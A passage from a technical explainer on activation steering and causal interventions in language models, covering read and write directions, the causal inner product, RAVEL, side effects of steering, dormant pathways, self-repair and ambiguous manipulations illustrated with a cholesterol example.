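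This correction separates the values if the directions are read directions, because a dot product of zero then means that the other values stay the same. If they are write directions, the correction turns them into read directions. In the two-feature example, correcting a gives (1, −0.75), and steering along it raises harmfulness but lowers rudeness.

The results on a smaller Llama model look more like the second case. A judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones and picked which put more emphasis on a given value, so 50 percent means no difference. The correction raised the steered answers' share from 55.2 to 56.8 percent for the target value and lowered it from 49.4 to 42.9 percent for the other three. Pan and colleagues subtract the second share from the first and report an improvement from 5.9 to 14.0 percent. But most of that improvement comes from less emphasis on the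 other values, which the uncorrected version changed less. The 256-token limit may also contribute, since an answer that focuses on one value has less room for the rest.

The correction did better on directions found with principal component analysis, which identifies the lines along which activations vary most. It raised the target from 53.3 to 57.5 percent while the other values stayed near 50 on average. Asking the model to emphasize a value scored 16.9 percent on the same measure, not significantly different from 14.0.

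### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to find write directions, which should change one feature at a time when added. Their method applies to the last layer of a language model, where the relation between the activations h and the output is simplest. The model has a vector u for every word in its vocabulary, and the probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(h·u).

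A direction for the concept male-to-female can be found by subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen", doing the same for other such pairs, and averaging the differences. This works as a read direction because its dot product with h is proportional to the log odds of the female word over the male one. A write direction has to raise these log odds without changing the log odds for any concept that can vary independently of it, such as English-to-French. Two concepts that can vary independently are called causally separable. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since one word can't be in both target languages.

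Ordinary angles between vectors don't determine which direction this is. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix, and every activation vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, can change the angles between word vectors but keeps all the products h·u, and so all the probabilities, the same. Training depends only on the probabilities, so there is no reason to expect separable concepts to be perpendicular in the ordinary sense. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a different way of multiplying two vectors under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

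To calculate it, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If you draw a word at random and learn that it is French, for example, that should not help you guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that each concept has a single direction that its word pairs share, and that there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space. The write direction is then

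write direction = C⁻¹ × read direction

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

The formula gives the right answer in the two-feature example if its assumptions hold. Suppose every word vector is s(1, −0.75) + t(0, 1.25), where s and t have variance one and are uncorrelated across words. Then C has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and C⁻¹ times x's read direction is (1, 0), which is a. If s and t instead had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give a vector along a − 0.5b. For each unit of harmfulness added, steering with this vector would lower rudeness by half a unit and raise Y by 0.5 instead of 2.

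In tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, word pairs aligned for 26 of 27 concepts, all except thing-to-part. On prompts such as "Long live the", adding the male-to-female write direction raised the log odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged, as the theory predicts. With enough steering, "queen" became the most likely next word.

Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but that is weak evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites later work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly argues that this pattern occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not. Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine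 of about 1/64. The steering test is better evidence because it measures changes in the output.

Even the steering test compares only selected words. In Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, three of the original researchers and a fourth point out that the odds between two words can stay constant while both lose probability to the rest of the vocabulary. They describe adding a probe's vector to an activation as a "type mismatch", since a probe is a rule for measuring activations and not itself an activation. Their alternative, dual steering, moves h in small steps. For each step they solve

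C(h) × step = ε × probe vector

where ε is a small number and C(h) is the covariance of the word vectors with each word weighted by its current probability. The 2023 method used one covariance matrix for every prompt. Here the matrix changes with h, and so does the write direction.

Dual steering provably reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change to everything else in the output distribution. The proof assumes that the probe measures the concept correctly wherever the edit takes h, and that changing the concept only moves probability within pairs such as "father" and "mother". In one test on Gemma-3-4B, the goal was to change the next word from a plain verb such as "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the probe vector also shifted probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering mostly moved it between the verb forms. Dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution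 better in other tests too, including when the probe did not meet the first assumption.

Both papers deal only with the last layer. Researchers usually steer in the middle of a network, where later layers transform the edited vector, and neither paper gives a method for finding a write direction there.

### Changing one attribute of a city

Researchers can also test directly whether an edit changes one thing at a time, without analyzing the geometry. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for this purpose. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), with more than 500 examples of each and at least four attributes per type. The attributes of a city, for instance, are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

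The test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, takes the part of the activation vector that supposedly holds the continent, and copies it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same edit to a run on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, the Iso score is how often the other attributes stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

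Huang and colleagues compared several methods for finding the relevant part of the vector in Llama2-7B. The table gives Disentangle scores, in percent, for some of them on entities and on prompt wordings that the methods were not trained on.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
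| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search trains a subspace so that copying it produces the intended change in the output. The multi-task version also penalizes changes to the other attributes. An edit that did nothing would score about 50 on prompts the model already answers correctly, with a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score of 100. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that, and the best method beat it by 10 to 16 points.

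An edit's side effects depend heavily on the training objective. When distributed alignment search was used to find a city's continent without a penalty for changing other attributes, copying the part of the representation it found also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. An experimenter who tested only the continent would have judged the edit successful. With the penalty, the continent was much easier to separate from the other attributes.

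Some pairs of attributes remained hard to separate under all five methods that used labeled examples, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. The Iso score cannot show why. The methods may have failed to find the right directions. But if the model works out a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, and the score penalizes an edit for doing what an ideal intervention would do.

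The kind of edit may also cause part of the shortfall. All the methods except the autoencoder split the vector into perpendicular parts, copy one and keep the rest. In the two-feature example, copying the part along a from a source with x = y = 0 into the original request sets x to −0.6, the same error as projecting out a. When the write directions overlap, no single perpendicular part both measures and changes x correctly.

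### Side effects in larger tests of steering

Most studies of steering measure side effects on behavior, which are only indirect evidence of a fat-handed edit. A feature for harmfulness might make a model refuse and also shorten its answers. Steering it would then change both behaviors without changing a second feature. Side effects may also come from pathways the model doesn't normally use.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made one of the broadest measurements of the side effects of steering. They defined 67 behaviors, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each behavior in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were made for. The researchers steered with each of these vectors at five strengths,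 and a separate model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors.

Significant side effects appeared in 33 to 50 percent of all the pairs tested. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular directions used.

A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in the effects. Most vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse, whatever else they did. Confounded data could produce this, because prompts that ask for initiative, thoroughness or deep explanations also tend to ask for more elaborate answers. Answer length explained at most 19 percent of the effects, so elaboration here involves more than word count.

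Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 percent of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. The cosine between two steering vectors cannot predict such a reversal, because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering. It explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that an edit would leave refusal unchanged, although researchers commonly use that check.

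The effect of steering A on behavior B need not match the effect of steering B on A, because the first depends on A's steering vector and B's read direction, while the second depends on B's steering vector and A's read direction. Ong and colleagues used this to forecast side effects without steering the model. They estimated how A's steering vector would change by the time it reached a later layer, using a linear map fitted to ordinary text, and took the dot product of the result with a probe for B. They correctly predicted whether B would rise or fall for 68 to 78 percent of the side effects they expected to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Their rankings of side effects had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones.

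A vector's side effect can be larger than its intended effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including persistence and risk calibration. All five mainly made the agent more autonomous. The persistence vector raised measured persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and measured autonomy by 1.29. Someone who had measured only persistence would have reported a moderate success and credited it to a persistence feature.

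*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of five steering methods on safety-related behavior in three models. Removing the refusal direction reduced scores on commonsense moral judgments by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements, shifted the models' political answers by as much as 25 percent to the right and 28 percent to the left. If hallucinating less caused these shifts, they would probably go in a more consistent direction. It seems more likely that the vectors for different models picked up different political content, although the paper doesn't attribute the effects to a mechanism.

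Stronger steering generally makes side effects worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using up to 500 target concepts and tests of fluency, reasoning, knowledge, bias and safety. No activation-editing method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing larger side effects overall.

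Some weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses. If any small disturbance helped, the gains would have remained, so the vectors probably encoded other properties along with the target. Controls like this can narrow down the source of a side effect without identifying every feature involved.

The size of the side effects also depends on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues steered the smaller model with difference-of-means vectors and measured the changes on scales from 0 to 2. The vectors strengthened the target concept by 0.31 points on English prompts and by the same amount on average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. But responses lost 0.27 points of relevance to the user's instruction in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and they lost 0.26 points of fluency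 in English and 0.58 in the others. Subtracting the side effects measured in English from the results in the other languages would therefore have corrected for less than half of the side effects there.

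## Edits that work through pathways the model does not normally use

An edit can act through a part of the network that doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs. The output may then match the researcher's prediction exactly, even though the unedited model never produces it that way.

### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for interchange interventions along a single direction. Such a patch changes the output only if the value along the direction differs between the two inputs and later layers respond when it changes. A direction can have both properties even if the model does not use it, because it can be the sum of two components that have one property each. One component is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other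 is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but stays the same on all normal inputs.

Two coordinates are enough to show this. Suppose h = (p, q), where p equals the input x, q is always 0, and later layers compute 2q. Let v = (0.71, 0.71), the unit vector halfway between the two axes. To patch along v from the input x = 5 into the input x = 1:

1. The source activation is (5, 0), and its value along v is 3.54.
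2. The original activation is (1, 0), and its value along v is 0.71.
3. The difference is 2.83. Adding 2.83v, which is (2, 2), to the original gives (3, 2).

Later layers now compute 4 instead of 0. The patch split the difference of 4 in p equally between p and q, so q changed even though it was 0 in both inputs.

The full example adds a third coordinate, r, which also equals x, and the output is y = 2q + r. On normal inputs q is 0, so the output comes entirely from r and y = x. The table shows the effect of copying different parts of the activation from x = 5 into the activation for x = 1.

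| What the patch copies | Edited (p, q, r) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| p | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| q | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| p and q | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The value along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| r | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying the value along v gives the same output as copying the value along r, even though copying v leaves r unchanged. Copying the values along both p and q has no effect, even though this larger patch contains v.

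### The name-position experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of a present and stop before the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes little.

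Training with distributed alignment search produced one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the 3,072 hidden activations of layer 8's MLP. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model answer "John". The test sentences used new names, places and templates.

The MLP turns its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, called the null space, have no effect on the outputs. Makelov and colleagues split the trained direction into a disconnected part inside the null space and a connected part outside it. In the table, "preference removed" is the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. A value above 100 percent means the preference reverses on average.

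| What the patch copies | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results resemble the three-coordinate example. The trained direction has a sizable effect, but most of it disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, the direction works about as well without the part that three of the name-copying heads ignore. This comparison is looser because no part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later layer.

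Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights have learned nothing about names, so a successful patch can't show that an MLP has learned anything about them. The researchers expect to find such directions in most MLPs located between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

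Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not without the direction's disconnected part. ROME rewrites a fact by changing an MLP's output weights, and earlier work had found that it succeeds even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 are nearly equivalent to editing activations along one direction, and that these edits fail almost completely without the disconnected part. So a successful ROME edit is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

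### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and call the results "simply discoveries about distributed representations". They argue that removing the disconnected part also makes good directions fail. In the three-coordinate example, the direction of r is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). By their calculation, patching with only the connected part produces 20 percent of the full effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

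However, the connected part in this calculation has a length of only 0.45, and a patch copies the value along a direction only if the vector has length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector, and they expect this to make the loss larger. In the toy example, rescaling instead brings the output back to 5. The test still can't distinguish r from v there, because the connected part of v also points along (0, 2, 1) and gives 5 after rescaling. This happens because the toy example has only one output number. The test can be informative for a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

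Wu and colleagues also correctly point out that the inputs determine how natural activations vary, and nothing keeps that variation out of the null space. A direction that follows that variation will usually have a disconnected part, so having one isn't a flaw. The GPT-2 result is suspicious because the connected part varied much less with name position than the disconnected part did.

In their reply, Atticus Geiger and his co-authors raise two objections to the experiments. First, the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues counter that several components usually share a signal, and that three with this effect would reliably change the answer. Second, in the factual experiment, the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may not work for any others. Geiger then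 joined the original team for the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. However, overfitting to particular names or templates can't explain the name-position result, because the test sentences were new.

The two groups also disagree about how to describe the network. Let a be the value along v, and b the value along (0.71, −0.71), which is perpendicular to v. Then

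y = 2q + r = 1.41a − 1.41b + r

On a normal input, each of the three terms has size x, so the network computes x − x + x. Patching along v from x = 5 into x = 1 changes this to 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, v always carries the input, and another direction cancels it on normal inputs. Wu and colleagues accept this as one valid description of the network. Makelov and colleagues agree that the toy example doesn't rule it out, but they find it implausible for real models. Strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many MLPs, and the results with random weights suggest that such directions exist whatever the MLP has learned.

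Makelov and colleagues say that a model uses a direction if the part of it that varies with the concept is also the part that affects the output, preferably in a component that other experiments have shown to matter. Wu and colleagues require that patching along the direction produce the answers predicted by a simple causal model of the task, at a high rate and on new examples. The residual-stream direction, which flips about 70 percent of answers, meets both standards. The MLP direction, which flips about 4 percent, meets neither. Wu and colleagues reproduced both rates. A direction that flipped most answers through a dormant pathway would meet the second standard but not the first.

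### Planting hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" in one task and between "is" and "are" in the other. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer when an edit pushed later activations outside their normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which edits depended on them.

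Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. With the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, the trained directions in GPT-2 succeeded on about 90 percent of new pronoun prompts, and a planted pathway produced most of the effect in at least 90 percent of these successes. A fourth kind, which kept every neuron within its normal range, produced most of the effect much less often. So a high success rate on new examples, which Wu and colleagues rely on, does not guarantee that an edit works through the model's normal mechanism.

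Liu and Chen measured how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of an edit's effect disappeared. With standard edits, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on unusual activity. They then prevented the search from using its original direction and the main line of variation in the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of prompts, and none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on unusual activity. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that real signals are spread over many directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task appeared to rely on unusual activity.

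These low rates don't refute Makelov and colleagues. Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside an MLP. Liu and Chen's check also caught at most 2.6 percent of planted cases in which only the combination of values was abnormal, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those in which individual neurons left their normal range.

### Activations the model would not produce

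Patching along v gave q a value of 2, although q is 0 on every normal input. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call activations outside the natural distribution divergent and show that even simple edits produce them. For example, suppose the natural values of two coordinates fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the center.

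In tests on Llama-based models, difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search all produced activations further from the natural ones than a natural comparison sample was. The measure of divergence was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another.

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and Wd = 0 for some change d, then W(h + d) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. A change is also harmless if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive and the change doesn't affect the value's sign.

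Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. In their example, class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network outputs A if any of three later units is active. The third unit becomes active only if the first two entries add up to more than the last two, which never happens naturally. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two entries now add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the third unit becomes active and the network outputs A, while the two units that normally detect A remain inactive. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also changes the output to A, but through one of the units that normally detect A, so success rates alone would not distinguish the two cases.

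An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a strong enough context signal makes the network answer C. Without the edit, a signal below 1 is never enough, but after the edit any signal above 0.75 is. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss this effect.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search:

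½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½cos(ĥ, c)

Here ĥ is the edited activation, and c is the average of natural activations in which the features already have the values the edit should produce. In a language-model experiment, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. A later experiment used only a modified version of the term for training, applied separately to each part of the activation that represents a feature. On an artificial task with ten classes, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Lower divergence was associated with better performance on classes left out of training, and divergence explained 73 percent of the variance in that performance.

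Keeping an edit closer to natural activations doesn't guarantee that it works through the right mechanism, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded through the normal one. This may be because a small edit can activate a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the normal pathway may take a larger edit.

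Penalizing unusual activity in later layers worked better in GPT-2. The share of pronoun successes that came mainly from easily detected pathways fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate also fell, from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions the model normally uses, at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways.

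### Self-repair

Pathways that are normally inactive can also make a real cause look weak. After researchers ablate a component, later components may change their output and partly restore the behavior, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small's name task, for example, backup heads copy the name when the usual heads are ablated.

Ablation can have very little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. Ablating the five main induction heads in each model removed only 3.6 percent of the gain from repetition in GPT-2 Large and 4.7 percent in GPT-2 Medium, but as much as 63.7 percent in another model. These figures don't show whether other heads took over after the ablation or had been contributing all along.

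*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for much apparent self-repair: some later parts of the model already oppose a component when the model is intact, and ablating the component also removes that opposition. Two made-up cases show why this matters. In both, a head adds 10 points to the score of the correct answer.

| | Intact score | Head at half strength | Head removed |
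|---|---|---|---|
| A later head subtracts 60 percent of what the first adds | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A backup adds 6, but only if the first head is missing | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Removing the head causes a 4-point drop in each case. In the case with opposition, this drop is the head's correct total effect, and no unusual pathway is involved. In the case with a backup, halving the head's output causes a larger drop than removing it. Removing the head activates the backup, which is inactive in normal runs, so the ablation is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary variation in the head.

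Both processes may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing from Pythia-410M, one at a time, ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text. The backup response grew, while the heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

Backup components are hard to find in an intact model because ablating one has as little effect as ablating an irrelevant component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes ablating the main components first, then looking for others whose ablation now has a larger effect. In the name task, this method recovered the known backup heads.

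Self-repair does not make an ablation fat-handed, because the backup responds to the loss of the head, so its effect on the output is part of the head's total effect. But a small total effect does not mean that the head contributes little in normal runs. To measure that contribution, researchers can ablate the head while holding the backup at its normal value, which is 0 in the made-up case. The score then falls by the full 10 points.

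### What kind of failure a dormant pathway is

A dormant pathway can be a second path around the feature, but it can also be a sign that the researcher edited the wrong variable. In the three-coordinate example, the network normally uses r, and patching along v leaves r at 1. The patch misses its target, unlike a fat-handed intervention, which changes its target along with something else. There is no side effect to subtract, because the experiment provides no information about r. The result only undermines the claim that v is the direction the model uses for x.

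By contrast, adding (0, 1, 1) to the activation would be a fat-handed intervention on r, because it raises both q and r by 1. The output rises by 3, but only 1 of that comes from r. Someone who knew about q could subtract the other 2.

After the name-position patch, the MLP's output varied strongly along the residual-stream direction that the name-copying heads respond to. So the patch changed the position signal, and probably changed the answer through it. This makes it a soft intervention on that signal through an unusual cause, and it may be valid. It is misleading only as evidence that the MLP normally supplies the signal.

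A hidden pathway can also lie between the feature and the output. Suppose a later unit responds only when r exceeds 10, and r never exceeds 5 on normal inputs. Setting r to 12 activates the unit, but only through r, so the edit can meet all of Woodward's conditions. The edit correctly shows what would happen if r were 12, but not what r does between 0 and 5. Steering vectors many times longer than the natural variation, like those that Shih and colleagues measured, can activate such pathways even if their direction is exactly right.

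### Whether an edit has to stay natural

How much it matters that an edit works through a dormant pathway depends on the claim the edit is meant to support. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway that does X" from finding "the computational pathway that does X". Such an edit can show that the network contains a pathway that does X, but not how the model normally does X.

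An edit supports a claim about normal behavior only if the computation that carries its effect to the output also takes place in normal runs. The edited activation itself need not be natural, since an unnatural change doesn't undermine the claim if it has no effect on later layers. An edit close to natural activations can still work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen define a misleading edit in nearly these terms, as one whose effect depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

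Requiring natural activations would also rule out some necessary experiments. If harmful requests in the data are always rude, no natural activation represents a request as harmful and polite. A researcher has to create that combination to find out which of the two features causes refusal. The training term proposed by Grant and colleagues does not help here, because there are no natural examples of the combination to average.

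## Ambiguous manipulations, where one setting can be produced in several ways

An intervention can avoid every side path and still have no single effect, because there may be several ways to produce the value it sets. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. Theories of intervention usually assume that manipulations are unambiguous, so that if we set exactly one variable, we can predict what follows without knowing how we set it.

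### Total cholesterol and heart disease

In their hypothetical example, researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend low-cholesterol diets. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give quite different results.

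Suppose HDL is high in 20 percent of people and LDL is high in 40 percent, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are high. The last two columns give the chance of heart disease in two versions of the example.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
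|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium makes the chance of heart disease 0.1 if the treatment makes HDL high and LDL low, and 0.8 if it makes HDL low and LDL high. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same setting could prevent most heart disease or make it much more common. Only the medium setting is ambiguous, because low and high total cholesterol each correspond to just one combination of HDL and LDL.

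Observational data give a third answer. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the rate of heart disease is

(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

The risk of 0.61 is an average of 0.1 and 0.8, weighted by how often each combination occurs naturally. Nobody in this group has that risk, and a treatment need not produce the combinations in those proportions.

A randomized trial doesn't solve the problem. If the drug works by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the result will be 0.1. A drug with the opposite effects will give 0.8, and one that works the first way in half the patients and the second way in the rest will give 0.45. Random assignment determines who takes the drug, but not how the drug produces medium cholesterol. Researchers can't tell from one trial's data that the result depends on the choice of drug.

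Spirtes and Scheines consider such a report misleading. They suggest giving the whole range of possible effects, averaging over the possibilities with a prior probability for each, or answering "can't tell".

Holding HDL fixed, as one would hold fixed a variable that a fat-handed intervention disturbs, doesn't resolve the ambiguity about total cholesterol. Total cholesterol can then change only through LDL, so the experiment becomes one on LDL. As Dong points out, this amounts to replacing total cholesterol with its components. Statistical adjustment for confounders doesn't help either, because the example contains no confounding.

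### The same variable with different outcomes

In the second version of the example, both ways of producing medium cholesterol lead to a heart disease risk of 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines call the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease determinate in this case. The observed rate among people with medium cholesterol is also 0.3, so here it correctly predicts the result of an intervention.

The effect of total cholesterol on other diseases remains indeterminate. HDL also causes Disease 1, and LDL causes Disease 2. If a treatment produces medium cholesterol through high HDL and low LDL, 90 percent of patients get Disease 1 and 30 percent get Disease 2. If it does so through low HDL and high LDL, 20 percent get Disease 1 and 80 percent get Disease 2. Whether a variable is a suitable cause therefore depends on the outcome. Total cholesterol is suitable for a study of heart disease, but not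 of Disease 1 or Disease 2.

The general condition is that once X has a given value, differences among the realizations of that value make no further difference to Y, or to the probability of Y. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, introduces this idea under the name of conditional irrelevance, and he spells it out in *Downward Causation and Levels*. Suppose L stands for a large set of lower-level variables, U for a much smaller set of upper-level ones, and E for the outcome. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if

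1. some interventions on L change E,
2. some interventions on U change E, and
3. when interventions hold U at a value, further interventions on L that are compatible with this value leave E unchanged.

Woodward's main example is a gas. Fully describing its molecules requires more than 10²⁴ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. Very many molecular arrangements have the same temperature, and all but a vanishingly small set of them have the same effect on the pressure. But explaining the gas's specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, requires quantum mechanics.

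The condition as stated is strict. In the cholesterol example, it requires the two risks to be exactly equal, and standard methods of causal search assume that such coincidences don't occur. Spirtes and Scheines had to modify that assumption to allow for determinate effects. Woodward accepts weaker versions of the condition. The lower-level differences may be irrelevant only for most values, or only for the values most likely to occur, or U may account for most of the variation in E that L explains. If the two risks were 0.29 and 0.31, a doctor could safely ignore the difference. Woodward acknowledges that each weaker version lets some ambiguity back in.

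### Constructing variables from low-level data

Woodward credits much of this idea to Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, who use it to construct high-level variables when nobody knows in advance which ones matter. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) starts with images made of many pixels and a behavior that the images may trigger. It puts two images in the same causal class if changing the picture to either one would give the behavior the same probability. The high-level cause is the variable that records which class an image belongs to, so every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on the behavior.

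In the first version of the cholesterol example, the four combinations of HDL and LDL carry four different risks, so the procedure merges none of them. In the second version, it merges the two medium combinations, and the result is total cholesterol.

Classes based on prediction can differ from classes based on causation. In Chalupka and colleagues' example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Horizontal bars make the behavior more likely. Vertical bars have no effect on it, but a hidden factor produces both the vertical bars and some of the behavior. Sorting images by what they predict about the behavior therefore gives four classes, while sorting them by their effect on it gives only two, with and without a horizontal bar, because drawing a vertical bar into an image does not change the behavior. This is why Woodward states conditional irrelevance in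 terms of interventions rather than statistical independence.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in cases of exact coincidence, each causal class consists of one or more whole predictive classes. Researchers can therefore use observational data to sort the images into predictive classes, test one image from each class in an experiment, and merge the classes whose test images have the same effect. In the example, this takes four tests instead of one for every possible image.

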